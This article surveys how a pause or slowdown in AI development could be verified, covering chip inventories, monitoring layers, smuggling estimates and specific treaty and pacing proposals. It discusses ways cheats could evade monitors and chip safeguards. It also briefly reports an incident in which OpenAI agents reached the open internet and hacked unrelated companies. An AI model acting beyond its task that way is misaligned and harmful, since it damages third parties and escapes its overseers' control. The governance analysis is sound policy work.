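# Can a pause or slowdown in AI development be verified in time?

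## What does it mean to verify a pause in AI development?

Verification is how the parties to an agreement satisfy one another that they are keeping its rules. States already do this for nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear technology to military use. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines what each of the agency's methods might offer for AI.

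A pause in AI development is an agreed halt to a defined kind of work, such as training models above a set scale. A slowdown, also called pacing, limits the speed of development without halting it. Both require each party to give up progress that a rival might keep making in secret. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain from cooperating but fail to do so because neither can rely on the other. Better verification can change the outcome. For example, late in the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

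Verification means detecting violations and doesn't include enforcement, the response to them. Proof that everyone follows a rule also doesn't show that the rule is effective. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verifier could be sure that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train and still not know whether the rule had addressed the danger that prompted it.

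The field took its present shape in 2023, when Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* set out a design in which AI chips log traces of their work and inspectors sample the chips to catch forbidden training runs. In 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Wasil, Reed and colleagues, compiled ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres, from satellite images to chips that report their own location. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a firm that sells verification work, traces the field back further, to a paper published a month before OpenAI's language model GPT-3 came out in 2020.

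### Training, inference and compute

A modern AI model is a large neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights by passing large amounts of data through the network. Inference means running the trained model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both need compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply.

The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that its chips perform. Shavit put the output of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need about 116 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and longer in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Because data centres hold many kinds of chip, analysts convert their capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same performance.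 A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws roughly 10 megawatts of power, based on figures in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). An agreement can set its compute threshold, the level above which duties or bans apply, in FLOP, which measure the work done, or in H100-equivalents, which measure the capacity to do it.

### Why monitor chips?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for monitoring chips rather than the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI development also needs. Frontier training is hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips, housed in large buildings that need a lot of power and cooling. Inspectors can count chips and look up their performance. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing time. Algorithms have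 none of these properties. Once an algorithm is published, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Talent is even harder to measure, and government attempts to control it soon conflict with civil liberties.

Verification is also easier because few firms make the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC depends on, and Koopmanschap and Barten count only three producers of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips. A verifier with access to those factories could track new chips from the time they are made.

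An observer can't tell from the outside what a chip is being used for. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of its work notes, so an owner's claim that a building full of chips is used only for inference needs checking. Shavit compares the difficulty with uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long they run and how they are configured. Compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do, because better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations. Some proposals would therefore restrict research too, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could verify such restrictions.

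### Three tasks

The work of verifying a pause divides into finding the chips, checking what known chips do, and detecting covert projects.

Finding the chips means building an inventory. Owners declare the chips they already have, and the verifier tracks new ones from the factory to a declared data centre, a site open to the agreed checks. The verifier then has to establish what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues divide this into checking whether the declared work took place as described, whether it complies with the rules, and whether the same chips did anything else. Detecting covert projects means using satellite images, power data, informants and spies to look for undeclared development, usually on chips missing from the inventory.

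The tasks depend on each other. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if every new chip goes into a monitored site, finding hidden chips is mainly a problem when the agreement begins, because the secret stock can no longer grow. The search has to continue indefinitely if new chips can be diverted from factories.

A pause is demanding to verify because it needs all three. A party to a pause has to show that something did not happen anywhere under its control, whereas a developer that wants to show which data went into one model has to prove only one fact about one training run. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can skip some of the steps for narrower claims. To verify a claim of absence, it has to account for substantially all large-scale computing. The scheme is then only as strong as its weakest part, since a sensible cheat will pick the route with the least chance of discovery. For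 example, excellent monitoring of declared data centres adds little if a state can fill an undeclared one. The scheme may even be slightly weaker than this, because a cheat could also combine small violations of several kinds, each below the level that the checks would detect.

### Missed violations, false alarms and secrets

In the literature on verification, the prover is the party that must show compliance and the verifier is the party that checks it. The terms come from computer security. In a treaty between two states, each state is both prover and verifier. Shavit assumes a prover that would gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant, which reasonably describes a government that wants both the treaty and a model the treaty forbids.

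A check can fail by missing a violation. Suppose a fraction *q* of a prover's chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors examine *s* chips at random. The chance that they miss every chip involved is (1 − *q*)^*s*. If *q* is 1 per cent, they must examine about 230 chips to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. Shavit's formula also allows for the possibility that a chip used in the run kept no trace of it. For a world with 10 million chips, Shavit calculated that inspectors would need about 6,000 chip examinations a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of roughly 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days. To catch runs the size of GPT-3, some 400 times smaller, they would need 2.4 million examinations a year. Both figures assume logging features that many chips already in use lack, but lower thresholds generally require more checking.

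Verification tests can also raise false alarms. A test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest sites would produce about ten baseless accusations in every 1,000 inspections of such sites, and an accused government might well conclude that its rival was looking for secrets or for a pretext to leave the agreement. Making the test less sensitive would reduce these accusations but let more cheating go undetected. Baker and colleagues suggest handling doubtful results in steps. The verifier would first ask for clarification and, if the doubt remained, go on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips or partial penalties.

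Verification also needs to be fast. Wasil and colleagues want warning signs before a violator has gained any meaningful advantage. In the formal model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the other side has less time to respond the longer a pause lasts, because the available compute keeps growing and a secret project reaches the frozen frontier sooner. A method that takes three months to detect a violation might be adequate in the first year of an agreement and too slow in the third.

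Verification would be much easier if the verifier could see everything a data centre has computed, but a full account would include model weights, training data and code, which a company guards from competitors and a state may guard for military reasons. Baker and colleagues regard the ownership and location of chips as much less sensitive than their use, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more cautious and warns that even location or total capacity could reveal other strategic information. The verifier also has information to protect, as Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification*. A test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and a prover that sees the questions in advance can train a model to pass.

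### From a company's promise to a treaty between rivals

How good the evidence has to be depends on who is pausing and who needs to believe it.

When one company pauses voluntarily, it chooses what to halt and can restart whenever it likes. Outsiders have only its word and whatever access it gives an auditor. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight, which is surely right if others are to rely on the claim. But nobody else has to give anything up because of the announcement, so modest evidence may be enough.

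A domestic rule binds companies that would rather not pause, and each will want to know that its competitors are obeying. The government has strong tools to check and enforce compliance, since it can require records, send inspectors and prosecute. MIRI expects some methods designed for treaties to be excessive for a domestic rule, since companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law.

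Most of those advantages disappear between rival states. No court has authority over them, and the prover is a government that commands its own police, intelligence services and hackers, so a foreign government can place little trust in its domestic enforcement. The prover also has unlimited physical access to its own chips, which according to Shavit is enough to defeat their built-in protections, although later inspection may reveal the damage. It can also order several companies to contribute a few chips each to a hidden run, so that no company's share looks suspicious.

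Distrust also raises the standard of proof. For example, a check might catch 90 per cent of violations and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, a verifier that initially put the chance of cheating at 10 per cent would lower it to about 1 per cent, while one that started at 50 per cent would lower it only to about 9 per cent. To get down to 1 per cent, the more suspicious verifier would need a check that catches about 99 per cent of violations.

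The protection of secrets has to improve at the same time. Confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips, lets two parties run agreed code on data that neither shows to the other. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to keep state secrets from the United States or China. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) find that many of their mechanisms also apply to domestic rules. Mechanisms designed for domestic rules, however, won't necessarily work for international agreements.

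### Six layers of verification

In a RAND working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues sort the possible verification methods into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the other layers.

1. Security features inside AI chips make the chips keep or sign records of their own work.
2. Network taps on the cables between chips capture traffic, which trusted equipment compares with the declared work.
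3. Analog sensors measure signals such as power use, while trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the total adds up.
4. Whistleblower programmes give employees a protected way, and a reason, to report violations.
5. Interviews with personnel may bring out contradictions or lies.
6. National intelligence agencies look for violations with or without the prover's cooperation.

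The list omits satellite images because Baker and colleagues class them as a supplement. They reason that a determined state could hide a data centre underground or under water.

Some layers are much closer to ready than others. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need little new technology, but nobody can say with confidence how well they would work against a state that picks a small, loyal team and watches it closely. The three technical layers could in principle give firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress on many open problems.

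Layers of verification reinforce each other because tampering with a chip or a sensor requires people, who can reveal it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254, not counting most of the staff who build and maintain the data centres. This safeguard will weaken if AI systems take over more of the research and engineering, since fewer people would then need to know about a violation.

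## What do the proposals assume can be checked?

How much a verifier has to see depends on the rule. Anyone with a view of the site can tell whether a company is building a new data centre. Enforcing a limit on how fast AI systems may help build their successors requires knowing which model did which piece of research inside a company, and when. The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 fall between these extremes.

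The proposals also differ on whether the means of checking already exist. MIRI's draft treaty and a US congressional bill on new data centres rely on inspectors, records and other familiar tools. The chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants evaluators inside AI companies immediately, but his plans for an agreement with China would need checks that nobody has built. Plan A, a scenario for a joint American and Chinese slowdown, depends on technology that one of its supporters expects within a year or two. The AI company employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter want the US government to help develop the tools, and a Washington think tank has drawn up a programme for developing them.

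### Stopping construction

The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez targets new data centres. By July 2026 the push for a moratorium was going mainstream among House Democrats, according to *AI & Tech Brief* (Guggenheim, 2026).

A halt to data centre construction is easy to verify. Large data centres take up land and draw a lot of power, builders need permits, and a domestic authority can send an inspector without negotiating with another government. Enforcement could begin as soon as the rule became law. But the halt wouldn't limit the use of existing data centres. One with 100,000 H100-equivalents, running at half its theoretical speed, would finish a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 116 days. Owners could presumably also install newer chips there unless the law forbade it.

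The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank behind the verification programme, objects to a ban on building data centres because it would slow AI research and withhold new computing power from work on other problems. Such a ban is easy to check partly because it applies regardless of how the AI is used. Restricting only the dangerous uses would give the verifier more to do.

### Banning large training runs

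MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), would restrict training directly. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would hold back superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades. The halt would cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They estimate that an agreement between the two powers without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

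The draft would make training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP illegal and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. To make these limits enforceable, the draft would ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips at monitored sites and would first check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

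The 16-chip limit works by making a forbidden run very slow. At Shavit's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100, and at 50 per cent use, 16 chips perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second,

or about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP a year. They would need about 1,980 years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which the ban begins, would take about four years. Lower-precision arithmetic, which H100s perform roughly twice as fast, would halve both times.

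The limit gives much less protection at the lower threshold. Sixteen chips reach 10²² FLOP in about 15 days, so the owner of a small unmonitored site could carry out a run that requires approval without seeking it. A cheat could also gather more chips than the rule allows. About 760 could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and about 32,000, costing around $1 billion at the 2025 price, could complete one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. The verifier can therefore miss a few stray groups of chips but not a hidden stock of several hundred. This standard is demanding because 760 chips, at roughly one kilowatt each, draw less than a megawatt, which is very little next to a modern data centre. A search would probably depend more on sales records and informants than on satellites.

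Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to monitor through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

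Scher and colleagues believe that their proposal would be "technically sufficient if implemented today", but that advances in AI would make it less effective and that the political will is missing. Their claim of technical sufficiency appears to conflict with Baker and colleagues' doubts about the technical layers of verification. Part of the explanation is that MIRI would give inspectors access to the chips to make up for immature technology. Scher and colleagues eventually want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, because finer control would permit more uses of AI with fewer intrusive inspections. Until those mechanisms exist, chip owners would have to accept inspectors and tighter limits on what they could run. Getting Washington and Beijing to let each other's inspectors in is a separate problem, and probably harder than the technical one.

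### Watching from inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with their task. Under his proposal, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

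Every frontier company would give employee-level access to a team from an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models. The evaluators would examine training processes as well as finished models, check whether the company was keeping its commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as expecting that they can check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". This would require no new hardware. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

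An embedded evaluator can observe only the company that grants them access, and a determined group there could still keep work off the systems that ordinary employees can see. These limits are tolerable when the evaluator's purpose is to back up the company's own promise, but they become a weakness once competitors risk falling behind by relying on the findings.

In the second essay, Amodei also asks for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend (both figures are from Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

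A waiting period is easier to check than a rate of progress because an evaluator can compare dates. The evaluator would still have to establish when training ended, whether the model advanced the frontier, which research it later contributed to and whether that research counted as safety work. The exemption for safety work is open to dispute, since a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. Even one undetected violation could matter, because Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that secretly skipped a 90-day wait could gain much of that time on its rivals.

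Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure where the frontier is, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. Evidence that IFP collected partly supports him. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had started a new, higher trend in capabilities, while Epoch AI, an independent research group, saw no recent speedup in its data as of August 2026. If measurements conflict on whether progress has accelerated, a treaty that limits acceleration will produce disputes even among honest parties.

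According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Amodei's plan for China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on AI self-improvement, which he models on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped nuclear missiles. The opinion piece objects that satellites can count missiles but can't measure a rate of self-improvement. It also cites the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance.

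The objection is right about anything a state might try to observe from outside. Evaluators inside Chinese companies could see much more, but Beijing would have to admit them and believe they weren't spies. Amodei acknowledges that verifying compliance would be a serious challenge. The full pause at the top of his ladder is an even more distant prospect, and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

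### Moving the chips into shared view

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by forecasters at the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and considers it plausible enough to aim for.

The verification scheme described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) deals mainly with where the chips are. The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then locate the existing stock. Most of it sits in data centres too large to hide, and the authors expect customer records to lead to much of the rest. They estimate that the search could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Both countries would then move their chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites",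 where the other side's auditors could install monitoring equipment and make sure nobody had tampered with it. Auditors at the factories would check that new chips went to the same sites.

For the remaining 1.5 per cent of the chips, the authors assume the worst case, in which a government has hidden them all and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. They calculate that this secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster.

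This standard is much looser than MIRI's. Suppose a country had a million H100-equivalents and hid 15,000 of them. At 50 per cent use, the hidden chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which MIRI's ban begins, in about 37 hours. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take a little over two years. MIRI would regard both as serious violations. The AI Futures Project can accept them if they don't lead to a decisive advantage while the agreement lasts, so the decade is the most important number in its plan. The plan also depends on the search succeeding. If auditors found 95 per cent of the chips instead of 98.5, the hidden stock would be more than three times as large.

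The hidden chips are also one reason the agreement has a deadline. Another is that arms control treaties tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, faltered in 2023 over Ukraine and expired in 2026. A third is that chips and algorithms keep improving. Once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous model, a few scattered machines could defeat the agreement. The proposal is therefore for the two countries to get what they need from it within a decade or two.

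In the early 2030s the signatories would begin training stronger models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. They would stop in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most gifted humans. As the ceiling rises, verifiers would have to judge what a model can do as well as how much compute went into it. If Lambert is right that the frontier is hard to measure, judging capability could be harder than finding the chips.

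The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that it is one to two years away. He contributed some of the scenario's text and discloses that he recently recommended grants to organisations working on the technology, so he has a closer view of the work than most commentators, but also a reason to be hopeful about it.

### Asking for the tools first

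In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools ..." (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The number of signatories later passed 1,300. They wanted the tools to be available if a slowdown ever became necessary, and senior executives signed too (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

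The request could cover many different policies, so it doesn't give a verifier anything definite to observe. But it does show that over a thousand employees of these companies think the means of pacing AI development are missing. OpenAI took the same position in a statement that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, saying it hoped to help develop "the tools and mechanisms that could make that possible".

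In August, IFP discussed the letter and tried to define what pacing would involve. Under its proposal, analysts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute from that research to safety work, protection against AI-driven harms or wider use of existing models. IFP doesn't think the current level of automation justifies this step, but it wants the plans ready in case the risks appear.

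Most of what these thresholds would measure happens inside the companies, such as how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people, how often a human reviews the work, and how far a company's internal models are ahead of those it sells. Companies rarely have to disclose these facts. According to IFP, neither California's law on frontier AI nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident in which its agents reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

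IFP thinks the US government might be able to enforce limits on American companies today by threatening legal action, but that a reliable international agreement would probably now require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. MIRI's account of how its treaty would begin is similar. The two organisations disagree mainly about whether such measures are worth the harm they would cause. IFP wants to restrict a few dangerous activities and leave everything else alone, and it warns that without better verification technology, pacing could amount to a pause.

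IFP suggests using chip security features, sensors, reruns of sampled work, and AI inspectors. The inspectors would examine confidential systems, report only whether the other side had broken the agreement, and then have their memories wiped. IFP considers none of these technologies mature. Even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification.

To speed this up, IFP proposes a consortium of industry and CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing. Hardware is one bottleneck, since a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. The consortium would lend equipment to researchers, coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre and run a contest in which teams make mock agreements about their own small clusters. Teams could win prizes for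 cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. The contest seems a sensible way to test equipment that governments would have strong reasons to attack, though a prize is a much weaker incentive to cheat than a lead in military AI.

IFP wants intelligence agencies to track foreign compute so that they can find data centres a rival hasn't declared. If governments need a deal before the verification equipment is ready, IFP expects these agencies to do much of the checking.

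### Who decides that the conditions have been met?

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, has asked who would decide when a pause's conditions are met. Better sensors can't settle that question, because a verifier can establish that nobody has trained a model above a threshold, but somebody else has to judge whether it is safe to raise the threshold.

MIRI's draft leaves open the details of when to lift the restrictions. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might do so after researchers have had years of success on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and have agreed on which methods work. Both conditions require judgement. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and each member might interpret the evidence according to whether it expected to win a renewed race. Plan A has a similar difficulty every time the two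 countries want to raise the capability ceiling.

A company that slows down voluntarily also decides for itself whether it has done enough. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its own progress on security and alignment. Amodei's proposed law would let an agency extend the waiting period. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the essay discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who would control it. He also expects large companies to use their many lawyers to shape the rules to their advantage. IFP shares part of this worry and wants to avoid a regulatory system that a small group of companies could use to concentrate power.

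The same question arises when an agreement begins. Under IFP's scheme, someone has to declare that a company has crossed a threshold, and the company holds most of the evidence. If the parties settled in advance who makes these decisions and on what evidence, the verifier would at least have a definite task.

Of two other proposals, whole-lab inspection assumes that inspectors can get access to an AI company's staff and records as well as its chips, and a "hardwired pause" assumes that the chips themselves can enforce the limit.

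| Proposal | What it restricts | What somebody must observe | How much cheating it can tolerate | Access it needs | Do the tools exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | New data centres | Construction | Little construction, but existing sites can go on training | Building sites and permits | Yes; checks could start once the bill became law |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some AI research | Location and use of nearly all chips; researchers' work | A few stray groups of chips, but not a stock of several hundred | Continuing physical access to chips; interviews with researchers | Yes, in its authors' view, with intrusive inspections |
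| Amodei's pacing plan | Speed of AI development, especially self-improvement | Safety practices, dates, and the research each model does | Less than the few months that separate leading companies | Employee-like access to each company | Yes at willing companies; not for a speed limit with China |
| Plan A | Training outside shared sites or above a moving capability ceiling | Location of chips, their workloads and what models can do | About 1.5 per cent of chips, for roughly a decade | Mutual audits of data centres and chip factories | Not yet; one to two years away, according to a supporter |
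| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet | Left open | Left open | Left open | No; the signatories ask for them |
| IFP's conditional pacing | Automated AI research above thresholds still to be set | How much research AI does and how closely people supervise it | No large undeclared data centres | Company information at home; monitoring equipment and intelligence abroad | Perhaps at home; not for a targeted international deal |
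| Whole-lab inspection | The work that an agreement forbids at AI companies | Staff, records and chips | Whatever a company could do out of the inspectors' sight | Entry to the whole company | Yes, according to those who favour inspectors |
| Hardwired pause | Forbidden uses of the chips | Whether the built-in limits work and remain intact | Only a small stock of chips without the limits | Chip design, manufacture and later inspection | No; chipmakers would have to build them in |

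## Can all the relevant chips be found?

MIRI's treaty and Plan A both depend on a list of nearly all the world's AI chips and their locations. Nobody has such a list, so a verifier would have to compile one from factory and sales records and visits to data centres, then search for any chips missing from it.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose monitoring both chips and data centres, but starting with the chips because they expect tracking them to be more reliable. They argue that secret data centres may be hard to find despite their size, whereas new chips pass through a few companies. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so a cheat could split a forbidden run among buildings that each look unremarkable.

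### From the factory to the data centre

An inventory would begin with production. A verifier could compare the separate counts kept by processor factories, packaging plants and suppliers of high-bandwidth memory. If memory makers had shipped enough parts for a million chips but the chip designers had declared only 900,000, the verifier would need an explanation for the other 100,000.

Production records show how many chips were made, which limits how many anyone could have hidden, but they don't show where the chips went. The factory may not know who the real buyer is. IFP describes how the Chinese company Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of finished chips, from TSMC in violation of US export controls. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that US rules now require chip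 factories to look more closely at who is ordering.

Sales and customs records link the chips to their first buyers. This works well for the largest companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chips are harder to trace when a small company resells them or buys them for somebody else. A buyer's nationality can also be misleading. In June 2026, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described an enforcement gap that had let an unknown number of chips go to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. New guidance from the US Commerce Department let companies that had bought controlled hardware without a licence keep using it until further notice.

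The next step is to count the chips at declared sites. Inspectors would compare what they found with the sales records and install cameras to make sure nobody moved the chips afterwards. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if the owners let inspectors in. (Chips that report their own location might eventually reduce the number of visits.)

Comparing a company's chip imports with a count of the chips at its sites can reveal a large discrepancy. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The missing 50,000 would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. The discrepancy doesn't prove that the chips went to China, and Epoch's model allows for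 the possibility that none did. It also doesn't show where they are now, since inspectors can count chips only in buildings they know about.

### How much of the stock is accounted for?

Public estimates of the world's stock of AI chips are rough because chip companies don't publish exact sales. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which together needed over 10 gigawatts of power. Epoch based this on financial reports and analysts' estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten use a later Epoch total of 20.2 million. They call these chips, but the number fits Epoch's other figures only as H100-equivalents. The two totals may be consistent, since Epoch estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and at that rate three months' growth would account for most of the gap.

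Of the 20.2 million, Epoch could trace 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to a particular company. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers, and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a more determined effort could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million, or 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for.

It is easier to find out who owns a chip than which building it is in. When Koopmanschap and Barten did their analysis, Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covered 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. By September 2026, it covered an estimated 44 per cent, across 86 sites. Epoch AI's researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports, permits and satellite images, then estimate how much computing power each one holds.

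Much of the missing 56 per cent is presumably in ordinary commercial data centres that Epoch hasn't studied, rather than in secret ones. A government could order the owners of commercial data centres to report their chips. IFP estimates that roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so American officials could assemble most of a world inventory under domestic law. A treaty with China would need an inventory that both countries accept, so Chinese inspectors would have to be able to check American records against the actual data centres.

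A verifier needs an accurate estimate of the total stock of chips as much as it needs a thorough search. If it has located 19.9 million H100-equivalents, it has found 98.5 per cent of the stock if the true total is 20.2 million, but only about 94 per cent if the total is 21.2 million. Without access to production records, a verifier could easily underestimate the total by that much, which would leave another million H100-equivalents hidden.

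### What smuggling shows about the records

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls rely largely on the same records that an inventory of chips would use, so the number of chips that have evaded the controls gives some indication of how reliable those records are.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total compute.

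Epoch made the estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had been diverted on their way to legitimate customers, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The largest case involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom US prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly describe only $510 million worth as reaching China. After adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling, Epoch arrived at a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the volume each might handle, which gave a median of 700,000.

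The weak point in Epoch's estimate is the share of smuggling assumed to be detected. Epoch's central guess is 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. The evidence from resellers helps a little, though the two methods may count some of the same chips.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable. A ChinaTalk analyst put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents.

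If Epoch's central estimate is right, about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute evaded controls backed by criminal penalties, twice the share that Plan A expects to miss.

A treaty might still find smuggled chips. Export controls don't give American inspectors access to Chinese data centres, and the Chinese government may know about many chips that the US government doesn't. If China joined an agreement, it could declare them, but the United States would have no sales records to check the declaration against. China could report 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, hide another 300,000, and still appear to have declared them all.

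The evidence may also understate what a government could do. Journalists can find resellers in China because reselling these chips isn't illegal there and the resellers advertise to attract customers. A secret state programme would have no reason to advertise.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: preventing violations at monitored sites, tracking new chips and finding undeclared ones. For each enforcement method, they ask what its "breaking point" is, meaning the size of training run or data centre at which it becomes ineffective.

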